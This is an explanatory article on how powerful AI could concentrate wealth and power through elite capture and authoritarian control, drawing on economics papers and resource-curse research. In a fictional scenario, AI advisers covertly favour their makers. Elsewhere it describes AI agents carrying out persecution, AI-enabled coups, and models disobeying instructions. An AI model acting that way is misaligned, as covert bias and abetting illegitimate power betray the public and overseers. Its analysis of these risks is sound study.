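# Elite capture and authoritarian control: how powerful AI could leave most people with little, and how it could play out in China and the United States

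## What are the two scenarios, and what do they assume about AI?

Some researchers fear that artificial intelligence (AI) able to do most of the work people are now paid to do could lead to elite capture and authoritarian control. Under elite capture, most of the income and decision-making power that AI creates goes to a small elite who own, command or have first access to the strongest AI, such as company leaders, large shareholders, heads of government and security chiefs. Under authoritarian control, a government stays in power through surveillance, persuasion and force, so people can neither remove it nor effectively oppose it. Much of the discussion concerns China and the United States, the two leading countries in AI development.

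Both scenarios assume powerful AI, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, including planning and running other systems, at least as well as people. Many writers call this "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), but they differ on how capable it has to be. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what a burst of AI-driven progress would bring, sets the threshold at the level of the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. AI could reach that threshold while roofers and plumbers still had work.

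### How each scenario would unfold

Elite capture begins with ordinary business decisions. A company finds that AI can handle its customer accounts, then its legal drafting, then the management of both, for less than it pays its staff, and competitors follow. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the water mill, the printing press and the spinning jenny as examples of earlier machines that each took over one kind of labour. People who lost such work could move to tasks that no machine did. Powerful AI could take over many kinds of work at once, leaving people fewer jobs to move to and letting employers pay less. The labour share, the part of national income paid for work, would then fall, and more would go to the owners of capital such as land, company shares and data centres. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda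 from the University of Oxford, explains that this would widen inequality because capital ownership is more unequal than the ability to earn a wage.

As most people lost income, they would also lose influence. Until now, very large projects have needed many willing people. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Someone had to convince all of them that the work was at least acceptable. An owner with an AI workforce could skip that step. If a handful of AI companies also came to supply most of the government's revenue, ministers would listen to them first, and the public would still vote but with less and less effect.

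Authoritarian control begins inside the state, with a government that automates surveillance and administration. Much of the raw material for surveillance already exists. Dafoe listed search queries, emails, location tracking and face recognition among the sources that could reveal a person's intentions and social circle. In administration, software does the work of tax inspectors and censors. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay, describes a data centre full of AI tax agents that would not leak, blow the whistle or resign when told to go after the government's opponents. Then the government automates force, with drones and robots that follow orders. An opposition movement now has trouble forming, because the state can spot it early and no one in the chain of command will refuse to crush it. The ruler may never have to cancel an election.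 Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, expected that some countries might keep a facade of free voting while the public exerted less and less control.

Either scenario can lead to the other. A ruler who has secured control can hand the AI industry to relatives and loyalists. Wealth can also buy lobbying, media and eventually power over the state, which Hadshar illustrates with a fictional story. In 2029 an American company, Apex AI, automates AI research. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it merges all national AI development under a classified council, where Apex holds three of nine seats. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue and unemployment is rising. The president proposes to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the computing power for American AI. The council's own models forecast economic collapse if he does, and the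 proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the economy has tripled, and the executives could take full control of the council but don't need to.

Nobody stages a coup in this scenario, and most citizens see nothing to worry about. Hadshar calls it very stylised, and it does depend on several developments favouring the companies at once: a sudden, self-accelerating jump in AI, official secrecy, and AI advisers that favour their makers in ways nobody can prove.

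Windows on Theory disputes part of the elite capture scenario, arguing that a "permanent underclass" is untenable as long as the United States remains a democracy. Few people in either party believe in unregulated markets on principle, and dislike of AI is one of the few sentiments that voters in both parties share, so a government facing widespread economic pain would have to respond. If so, elite capture cannot go very far until democracy has failed, and the political danger matters more than the economic one. But the argument assumes that elections still constrain the people in office. Hadshar doubts that they would, because AI could change the country faster than an election cycle can react, while lobbying and misinformation distort the vote. Owners who expect voters to tax away their gains also have a reason to weaken the vote.

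### Three kinds of loss

Absolute poverty, a smaller relative share of income and political powerlessness can occur separately, though discussions of this subject often conflate them. Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners. If AI triples the total to 300 and the workers' share drops from 60% to 25%, workers receive 75 and owners receive 225. No worker need be poorer than before, despite the much smaller share.

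Poverty would require harsher conditions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook-style review of AI risks, cites one economic analyst's estimate that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. The estimate covers only wages. A person with no wage can still live well on a state pension, a dividend or a universal basic income, as long as someone keeps paying it.

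Hadshar allows that AI might generate so much wealth that most people live in better material conditions than the richest do today, yet have no say in any important decision. Power concentration, in which fewer and fewer people make those decisions, can therefore happen without poverty. It can also happen without a coup. People in this position lack only political power, at least for a time. They stay comfortable only as long as the powerful allow it, and they have no way to object if the powerful change their minds.

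People can also have a vote but fear for their economic worth. Harari attributed the Brexit referendum result and the election of Donald Trump, both in 2016, to such voters. He contrasted them with the people who made the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutions, who were vital to the economy but lacked political power. His account of 2016 is debatable, but the contrast is still useful because the rulers needed what the revolutionaries contributed to the economy.

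### The shared premise

Rulers and owners have always needed other people's cooperation, which can be withdrawn. Workers can strike, taxpayers can hide their earnings, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can stall or resign. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes, drawing on political science, that even dictators depend on a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that dissatisfied supporters can abandon or overthrow them. Dafoe named the consent of military officers as one historical check on leaders, and warned that autonomous weapons could let a dictator do without it.

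Powerful AI could end the need for people in all four roles. Elite capture and authoritarian control both rest on this premise, which contains two claims. The first is that AI could do the work of soldiers and officials as well as that of clerks. The second is that needing people is what restrained the powerful, and the historical record on this is mixed. The Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, while the regime depended on human labour for everything it did. Being needed has therefore protected people only weakly at times, and some of the restraint has come from law, custom, conscience and rival powers. Hadshar even raises the possibility that rulers who felt permanently safe would have less reason to jail dissidents, though she does not find it very persuasive. Still, if the premise holds, a restraint that has operated in every past society would be gone.

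Neither scenario requires AI to disobey its operators. Much writing on AI danger concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that their makers or users intend, and imagines systems that escape human command. Harari instead considered AI dangerous because "it will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel". That was too confident, since Windows on Theory, eight years later, lists disobeying instructions among the faults of current models. But a ruler only needs AI to be more reliable than human servants. Better alignment may even increase this danger because, as Hadshar observes, people planning to seize power would hesitate to use AI that might turn on them.

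The assumption that AI is obedient also separates these scenarios from gradual disempowerment, a related scenario in which humans in general slowly lose influence as AI takes over the work of institutions. In that scenario, the elite may lose out along with everyone else.

### How the idea developed

An early version comes from the American left, in Peter Frase's essay, Jacobin's *Four Futures* (2011), which became a book in 2016. Frase assumed that automation would continue and asked what else would shape society after capitalism. According to P2P Foundation Wiki's *Four Futures*, the book distinguishes possible societies by whether goods are abundant or scarce and whether people live as equals or in a hierarchy. Equality gives communism under abundance and socialism under scarcity. Hierarchy under abundance gives "rentism", which is close to elite capture because profit comes mainly from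 owning property and no longer from other people's labour.

Hierarchy combined with scarcity produces "exterminism", the bleakest of Frase's four futures. Automation makes most people "superfluous from the standpoint of the ruling elite", as Frase puts it in a line quoted by the New Statesman, and in a damaged environment they also compete with the rich for space and resources. The poor become "merely a danger and an inconvenience", a phrase Szetela quotes in a journal review, and the rich may find it easier to kill them than to keep repressing them. A reviewer in Commonweal thought this worse than the world of *The Hunger Games*, where the ruling Capitol still needs labour. Exterminism depends on scarcity as well as automation, so it does not follow from powerful AI alone. Frase was not forecasting this outcome; Szetela reports that he expected some mixture of all four futures, with political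 struggle deciding the proportions.

Two texts published in 2018 made the link between AI and dictatorship a central concern. Dafoe's agenda, dated 27 August, put "robust totalitarianism" first among four sources of catastrophic risk, ahead of great-power war, misaligned AI and the erosion of values by competition. It also said that AI could help citizens organise, for example by letting an American voter pledge support to a third-party candidate on condition that 40% of the electorate did the same. However, Dafoe suspected that personal AI advisers good enough to inform every citizen would arrive late, close to the arrival of powerful AI itself, whereas surveillance tools can be built sooner.

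Harari's essay appeared in *The Atlantic* that October and reached far more people. He mainly argues that democracy and dictatorship are two ways of processing information. The Soviet Union sent information and decisions to one centre, which could not handle them, and its economy lagged far behind the American one. AI can handle them, and machine learning improves with more data, so centralised rule might gain an advantage from what used to be a handicap. Harari thought that by 2050 there might be a "useless class" whose members had lost first their economic value and then their political power, and he wrote that irrelevance is much harder to struggle against than exploitation.

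AI safety researchers then took up the subject. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, listed "authoritarian lock-in" beside loss of control, misuse and war. Lock-in is a situation that those in power can maintain for a very long time. In the same year Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine coined the term "intelligence curse" for their claim that those who live off AI revenue lose the incentive to invest in people. Their model is the rentier state, which gets most of its money from oil or another resource rather than from taxing its people's work. Other researchers studied the AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes state power by relying on AI in place of human supporters. The field was still tiny. As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of a few dozen people working on AI-driven power concentration and one public grant programme, worth $4 million. By 2026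 the worry had reached people close to the leading companies, and the Windows on Theory essay treats the underclass and the authoritarian turn as two forms of the same danger.

### How near powerful AI is

Progress on hard, well-defined intellectual problems has been fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the best models did little better than random guessing on a test of difficult science questions in early 2023, but outscored people with doctoral training in the subject by 2025. The paper estimates that larger training runs, better algorithms and later refinements together improved the best models as much as a more than thirtyfold increase in training computation each year would have. By mid-2026 an OpenAI model had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and even a summary of its reasoning filled 125 pages. These results don't measure most economically valuable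 work, and Windows on Theory, which reports the geometry result, also lists hallucination and laziness among current models' failings. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive vary by decades. Several heads of AI companies expect it within a few years. In a 2023 survey cited by Hadshar, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, a stricter standard than powerful AI has to meet. Forecasters on the website Metaculus, whose definition of a general AI system includes robotics tests and a two-hour conversation with suspicious judges, pointed to mid-2030 in February 2025. By July 2026 their estimate had moved back to October 2032, although the models had improved.

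## Would income move from workers to the owners of AI?

Whether AI moves income from workers to owners depends mostly on how well capital can replace labour. A courier firm with one driver gains little from a second ordinary van, since the driver can use only one at a time, but each self-driving van adds a full round of deliveries. Economists call ordinary vans complements to drivers and self-driving vans substitutes for them. Having more ordinary vans makes drivers scarcer and better paid.

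### Capital that replaces labour

A production function puts this into numbers. It gives an economy's total output, Y, from its capital, K, and its labour, L:

Y = [aK^r + (1−a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here a is the weight of capital in production, and r sets how easily capital replaces labour. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−r), is a more intuitive measure of this. With an elasticity of 2, firms use about 2% more machines per worker when machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers. As capital accumulates, the owners' share of income grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

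If a = 0.4, r = 0.5 and the workforce is fixed at L = 1, the elasticity is 2. With K = 1, output is 1 and workers receive 60% of it. If the capital stock then grows to 100, the bracket becomes 0.4 × √100 + 0.6 = 4.6, and output is 4.6² = 21.2. In a competitive market, the workers' share equals labour's part of the bracket, 0.6 out of 4.6, so it falls to 13%. But 13% of the larger output is 2.76, so the wage rises 4.6-fold from 0.6. Owners' income rises 46-fold, from 0.4 to 18.4.

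Everyone in this economy is richer, although the labour share has collapsed. Other values of r give very different results for the same hundredfold rise in capital:

| r | Elasticity | Output | Labour share | Wage compared with start | Owners' income compared with start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 99% | 2.7 times | 0.03 times |
| 0 (as a limit) | 1 | 6.3 | 60% | 6.3 times | 6.3 times |
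| 0.5 | 2 | 21.2 | 13% | 4.6 times | 46 times |
| 1 | infinite | 40.6 | 1.5% | unchanged | 100 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, owners as a group lose nearly all their income by accumulating so much capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, compares them to people who own the oases in a desert. While water is scarce, each owner gains by digging another oasis, but once they have dug enough to turn the desert into a swamp, their combined income has fallen. When r is 1, owners keep gaining as they accumulate more, and workers gain nothing.

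In the past, capital and labour have mostly been complements. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) puts the American elasticity at 0.92 for 1954 to 2019. At that value, adding capital alone would have raised the labour share slightly. The share fell instead, and one explanation is automation, which moves tasks from people to machines and so raises *a*.

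Autor and Kausik argue that a fall in labour's share of income is more likely to raise wages than to lower them, because output grows enough to offset the smaller share. They prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that the actual share is above that level in all twelve industrial countries they examined, which would mean that further automation raises the average wage. They also estimate that the falling share accounted for about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

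This estimate should be treated with caution because it depends on the choice of units, which a fact about the economy should not do. In the simplest version of their formula, with an elasticity of 1, the best labour share is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of capital per hour worked. For $200 of capital per hour, that gives 19%. In thousands of dollars, the same capital is 0.2, whose logarithm is negative, so the formula gives no best share. The result also assumes competition, and Autor and Kausik accept that if firms lower the labour share through market power, wages fall with it. They add that average wages can rise while wages in some sectors fall.

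### When AI can do the whole job

Powerful AI would push the economy towards the bottom row of the table. Suppose AI can do a bookkeeper's monthly work for $3,000 in chips and electricity. No employer will pay a bookkeeper more than $3,000 for the same work, however much the firm earns. If better software cuts the cost to $300, the limit on the wage falls to $300. Under perfect substitution, a wage cannot exceed the cost of AI doing the same job, and additional capital no longer raises wages because it no longer makes workers scarce.

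*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages could change as an economy approaches AGI, which it defines as AI that can perform every task humans can, a stricter standard than powerful AI. The model splits all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. As the threshold rises, workers lose tasks and compete for those that remain, which lowers their pay. But automation also makes investment more profitable, and the extra capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Whether wages rise or fall depends on whether automation or investment is faster.

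In the mildest of their four scenarios, machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both grow at roughly 2% a year, as is normal in rich countries. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise a little, then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth settles at 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large block of tasks, perhaps most office work, but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages also collapse in this scenario, then start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up.

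The paper's starting values imply a wage of about 1.4. After the collapse, the wage is 0.5, nearly two-thirds lower, and it stays there while output grows rapidly and the labour share falls toward zero.

Korinek and Suh assumed the dates in these scenarios, taking the range of 5 to 20 years from an estimate that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. They also assume a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the capital, so nobody in the model goes hungry when wages collapse. In a real country, many workers own very little and might go hungry. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, stresses that wages may decline even if full automation is never reached, provided automation proceeds quickly enough.

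*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) focuses more on where wages end up. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. He assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work given enough computing power ("compute"), and that compute keeps growing without limit. A worker is then worth the compute that their work saves. For example, a plumber's yearly wage cannot exceed the price of the chips, energy and machinery needed to replace the plumber for a year. Because the supply of human work is roughly fixed while compute grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

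His figures suggest this could take a while. He estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the low end, eight billion brains can perform 8 × 10^25, or 80,000 times as many as the computers. If AI needed as much computation as a brain does, computing capacity would have to grow by that factor to match human labour. For many jobs AI may need far less, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic, so the wait could be much shorter.

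Restrepo nonetheless concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way. They would earn the old wages, and the rest of the economy would lose what they now add to it. A competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its resources, so the move cannot be a net gain. Current wages must therefore be at least as high as the old ones.

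The argument fails in Korinek and Suh's economy because workers there need tools. Each worker starts with 4.6 units of capital, rented at about 0.16 per unit. After full automation, capital can do any job by itself and earns 0.5 per unit. Renting the old tools would then cost 2.3, which is more than the 2.1 that a worker can produce with them. Restrepo does state that his argument requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources. It fails if workers in the zone have to compete with AI for anything else. He expects AI to limit the damage by expanding the supply of land and energy. That may be right eventually, but almost all real work uses land, energy or equipment, so the guarantee is much weaker than it first appears.

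Even if total wages don't fall, some workers could lose a lot. According to Restrepo, when compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other work. When compute is plentiful and software is the constraint, each breakthrough spreads at once, and workers lose a large part of their pay as soon as AI can do the last task that only they could do. Meanwhile, workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do earn large temporary premiums.

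### Who would receive the income from capital

Trammell and Patel expect labour's share of income to fall to almost nothing, and they ask who would own the capital that earns the rest. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital lowered returns and raised wages as long as capital needed labour, and this kept inequality in check. They think full automation would remove that check.

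The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth and all wealth earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth is now, at 0.75. The highest figure on record for income in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But some kinds of wealth would probably earn more than others. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, and an ordinary house in Kansas City doesn't help make chips or robots. Company shares would gain much more, and their ownership is more unequal than that of wealth overall, with a Gini coefficient over 0.9. Differences in saving and in returns would widen the gap with each generation, unless owners shared their gains or governments taxed them.

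For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, mostly by importing equipment and methods that made their underused labour more productive. If labour adds little to output, poor countries will lose this way of catching up. Those with the right natural resources could do better, but Trammell and Patel estimate that only about 5% of world income goes to natural resources.

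Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, responded that he kept losing track of the separate parts of this argument, including how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. In the worked example, 100 units of capital produce an output of 21.2. Trammell and Patel cite a depreciation rate of 30% a year for the graphics chips that run AI. At that rate, the economy would need 30 units a year just to replace what wears out, more than its entire output, so it could never have built up 100 units. Capital can grow by itself only if machines produce more than their own replacements.

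The essay doesn't say when this might happen, but it cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when machines could automate all human work was just after 2100, with a 25% chance by 2058. Researchers gave a much earlier date, 2047, for AI that could do all human tasks, which suggests that the wording of the question strongly affects the answers.

### Work that AI might leave to people

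Economists often answer fears of automation with comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two parties gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose AI can produce 10 contracts or 10 illustrations in an hour of computing time, while a person can produce 1 contract or 5 illustrations in an hour. It makes sense for AI to write the contracts and people to draw the illustrations. But AI could draw those 5 illustrations in half an hour, so if computing costs $4 an hour, the illustrator earns at most $2 an hour.

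In Restrepo's general version, when AI is very large compared with the human workforce, it produces both goods and its costs set the price of each. So even if AI can substitute perfectly for people, comparative advantage is still a reason to expect that they could find work, but it sets no minimum on what they earn. A wage of $2 an hour may not cover food and rent, especially if data centres are competing for the same land and electricity.

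Some work might stay human because people want it to. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when AI can technically do everything. Restrepo is less hopeful. In his model, people may well keep work that growth does not depend on, such as crafts, hospitality and live performance, but their pay stays below the cost of replacing them with compute, since otherwise somebody would replace them. He doubts that the "human touch" is an exception, and asks whether a patient would still insist on a human therapist if an AI system matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. Trammell and Patel add that their argument holds even if machines do not take over every job, as long as buyers regard the machine version as a fairly close substitute and do not shift their spending to the human version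 as machine-made goods become plentiful.

The disagreement is about whether some buyers would refuse the machine version at any price. Football supporters might refuse to watch machines play, and a constitution can require a human judge. The cost of compute does not limit pay in such work. But for these jobs to support most of a workforce, there would have to be a great many of them, and people with money would have to keep spending a steady share of their growing incomes on them. Everyone who had lost other work would also be competing for them. The objection therefore depends on machines being imperfect substitutes for people in some work, which may be true, but it does not show how much work that would be.

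The same goes for bottlenecks. If AI can write software a thousand times faster but every project still waits for a person to approve it, approvals become extremely valuable. Trammell and Patel accept that demand for labour would soar if AI left people as the bottleneck for important goods and services, and that the labour share could then even rise. This is the top row of the table, where workers end up with 99% of income. Restrepo replies that bottlenecks are also the tasks most worth automating, so with enough compute all of them are eventually automated. If he is right, bottlenecks only delay the shift of income away from workers, though the delay could last decades, which would matter to the people working then.

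Bottlenecks in natural resources would hurt workers. Korinek and Suh reran their mildest scenario with 10% of income going to a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals. Wages peaked after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour was no longer scarce, even though some tasks always required people. The fixed supply held back the investment that would otherwise have kept wages rising.

### Competition among AI companies

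Owners of capital could gain a lot even if the companies that develop AI gain little. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, thought the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. Training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so the firm with the most customers can spread its training costs over more of them.

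In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree, mainly because companies they call fast followers can imitate the leading models at much lower cost. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. By late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a considerably better one for just over $5 million, not counting the research that made this possible. Goldstein and Salib argue that fast followers can keep doing this because training costs halve roughly every eight months and each further gain at the frontier takes vastly more computation than the last. Prices have fallen too. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input for o3, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that replaced it in August 2025. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that having the most users gives an AI company a lasting lead, as it does in social media. Developers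 now improve models largely by letting them practise on problems with checkable answers, and user data contributes little to that.

They describe a scenario of where this might lead, chosen because it is surprising. World output grows by 10% a year to $672 trillion in 2045. Four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy and each have $10 trillion in revenue. Competition holds their profit margins to 1%, about the same as an American grocery store's, so each earns $100 billion. Their combined profit is 0.06% of world output. Almost all the benefit goes to other people, and wealth inequality may be lower than today, although the companies are still immensely powerful.

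But in this scenario the other 99% of the companies' revenue pays mostly for energy and computing, so much of it becomes income for whoever owns the power stations, data centres and chip factories. Goldstein and Salib concede that a supplier with market power could capture the surplus, and they regard the markets for chips and cloud computing as more concentrated than the market for models.

Cheaper AI also lowers both the price of what a household buys and the limit on what its members can earn. The bookkeeper's limit fell this way when the cost of AI dropped from $3,000 to $300. A family with shares, or with a job that AI cannot do, gains overall, but one that lives on replaceable work could easily lose more in wages than it saves on purchases. Under perfect substitution, competition is still a good reason to doubt that a few AI companies will end up owning everything, but it does not protect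 wages and may lower them faster by making AI cheaper.

### What the figures show so far

The American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to the official data that Autor and Kausik use. Trammell and Patel cite a more recent capital share of up to 44% in businesses outside farming, which would leave about 56% for labour, though they note that the capital share for the whole economy is lower and has changed less. The fall up to 2019 came before ChatGPT, so it cannot be evidence of what generative AI does to incomes. Economists have blamed earlier automation, globalisation, weaker unions and the rise of dominant firms, and they differ on how much each contributed. The fall shows that the labour share can decline for decades without mass unemployment.

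In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their 2025 Stanford "Canaries" study. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. It did not find that AI was displacing workers in general. The gap is roughly what one would expect if AI were taking over routine beginners' work, since an employer can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone. However, other things could produce the same gap, such as technology firms cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic.

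Revenues at the AI companies have grown very quickly, although outsiders know them only roughly. Goldstein and Salib used a forecast of more than $13 billion for OpenAI in 2025. Axios (September 2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, cited unnamed sources for a figure of nearly $70 billion. Less than seven weeks earlier, The Business Times (August 2026), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, put it at just over $40 billion. These figures project recent income over a whole year, so a strong month or a change of method can move them a lot, and they are not comparable with what a company took in during 2025. For Anthropic, Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, cited one source for a figure of more than $65 billion. If the Axios and Reuters figures are right, the two companies together take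 in about $135 billion a year, or 0.12% of a world output of $110 trillion.

Little of that had become profit when Goldstein and Salib wrote. The leading developers were running at a significant loss, probably because they were investing so much. For now, their owners gain mainly through the rising value of their shares. Reuters, citing Bloomberg News, reported that OpenAI aimed to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*, September 2026).

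Few people own much of this kind of wealth. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the richest 1% of American households held 54% of all publicly traded shares held by households, the next 9% held 39%, and the poorest half held 1%. In 2022, 42% of Americans had no shares at all. Ownership of private companies is even more concentrated, and their share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. While a start-up is private, its growth mostly enriches its founders, early employees and large investors. Small savers may get some of the gains indirectly, for example through shares in Microsoft, which has a stake in OpenAI. If OpenAI listed on the stock market, they could buy its shares directly, but at a price that already reflects its rise towards a trillion dollars.

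## Why might the powerful stop providing for people they no longer need?

People who can no longer earn a living could still live well if governments or the owners of AI supported them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine doubt that this support would last. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, they argue that states and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the position of whoever is in charge. Powerful AI could weaken both reasons.

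### From revenue to bargaining power

Most rich countries' governments rely on taxing what workers earn and buy. In 2022, taxes on company profits made up only 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. If AI took over most work, the argument goes, wages would shrink and profits would grow. Governments would come to depend on taxing AI companies, the firms that use AI, and the firms that supply chips and electricity.

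Governments have less financial reason to spend money on people who will never earn a taxable wage. Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's schooling, and the child grows up to pay $300,000 more in tax than an unschooled adult would. Even a government that cared only about revenue would fund the school. If the adult will never earn a taxable wage, the schooling costs the same but brings in no extra tax, while $100,000 spent on power lines for a data centre still brings in revenue. The same reasoning applies to public transport, small-business support and unemployment benefits.

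Companies face a similar choice. Silicon Valley firms offered programmers stock options, free meals and a laundry service because the firms badly needed them and rivals were trying to hire them. An employer has no such reason to offer these benefits to workers it can replace.

As investment in people falls, they have less income to organise with and less work to withhold, so they are less able to resist the next cut. Until now the process has mostly worked in the other direction. Educated workers made their states richer and became harder to do without, so they could demand more.

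Some people reply that customers will still want humans to do certain jobs, and their usual example is teaching. Drago and Laine accept that parents may want human teachers, but ask who would pay the teachers once neither the state nor the parents' employers gain from the children's education.

Owners as a group don't get richer by funding their own customers, though one company may gain from another company's taxes. This weakens another objection, that owners can't let everyone else become poor because companies need customers. If owners pay $100 in tax, the government gives it to the public, and the public spends it on the owners' products, the owners have got their $100 back but given away the products. They could instead trade with each other in land, energy, computing power and robots, and use the output for whatever they want, such as longer lives or a colony on Mars.

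Drago and Laine suggest watching where state revenue comes from for signs of the curse. Oil provides about 30% of it in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. AI's share is far smaller. Even if the US government took all the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, about $135 billion a year according to press reports, that would equal less than 3% of the roughly $5 trillion it now collects.

### What happened in oil states

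The intelligence curse is named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be worse governed, and sometimes poorer, than their other advantages would suggest. One of Drago and Laine's examples is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, but where 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. It isn't a very good example, because most of that wealth is still in the ground and the World Bank, in the passage they quote, blames war and political upheaval. Comparisons across many countries are more informative.

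Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its fuel exports as a share of its economy. Greater reliance on oil went with a lower score five years later, after allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's earlier score. Reliance on the scale of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports equalled about 45% of the economy, lowered the score by about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not.

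The contrast with farming supports Drago and Laine's argument. Farms employ many people and their earnings go mostly to private owners, whereas an oil field needs few workers and its earnings often go straight to the state. Ross described several ways this could keep a ruler in power. The ruler can spend the money on favours or the police, or leave people untaxed so that they don't demand a say in return. The economy can also grow without the educated, urban workforce that has pushed for democracy elsewhere. Spending on favours doesn't fit the intelligence curse well, because a ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may still pay them to stay quiet. Ross also quoted a sceptic, John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand democracy.

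A larger problem is that countries differ in ways nobody measured. A badly governed country may fail to build other industries, so that oil makes up most of a small economy. Bad government would then explain both the reliance on oil and the lack of democracy. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself over time, a method called fixed effects. Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he did this.

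Haber and Menaldo (2011) built *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* around this objection. They collected data going back to 1800, followed countries over time, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to prevent democracy. Of 53 resource-reliant countries, they judged that 45 had benefited or been unaffected and that eight might have suffered.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the two centuries of data could reveal little about that effect. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so at more than twice the rate of countries with it, and the effect of oil held up under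 fixed effects. Andersen and Ross also criticised Haber and Menaldo's 53 country histories for lacking a control group, since many oil states became more democratic but states without oil did so even more.

Ross was defending his own earlier finding, but the explanation for the change around 1980 is convincing. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, and the money began to reach rulers. If this explanation is right, oil helped dictators only once they controlled the revenue. For AI, it matters whether a government collects the money or private companies keep it. But unlike the old oil companies, which were mostly foreign, American AI companies earn much of their money in their home country and can lobby its government.

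Andersen and Ross also found only that oil makes a dictatorship less likely to become a democracy, not that it turns democracies into dictatorships. Even that effect isn't universal. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, an article in a Columbia University journal, reports Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without it. He argues that the rich have less to fear from voters when oil can pay for public services and keep their taxes low. AI revenue could make the rich less afraid of democracy in the same way.

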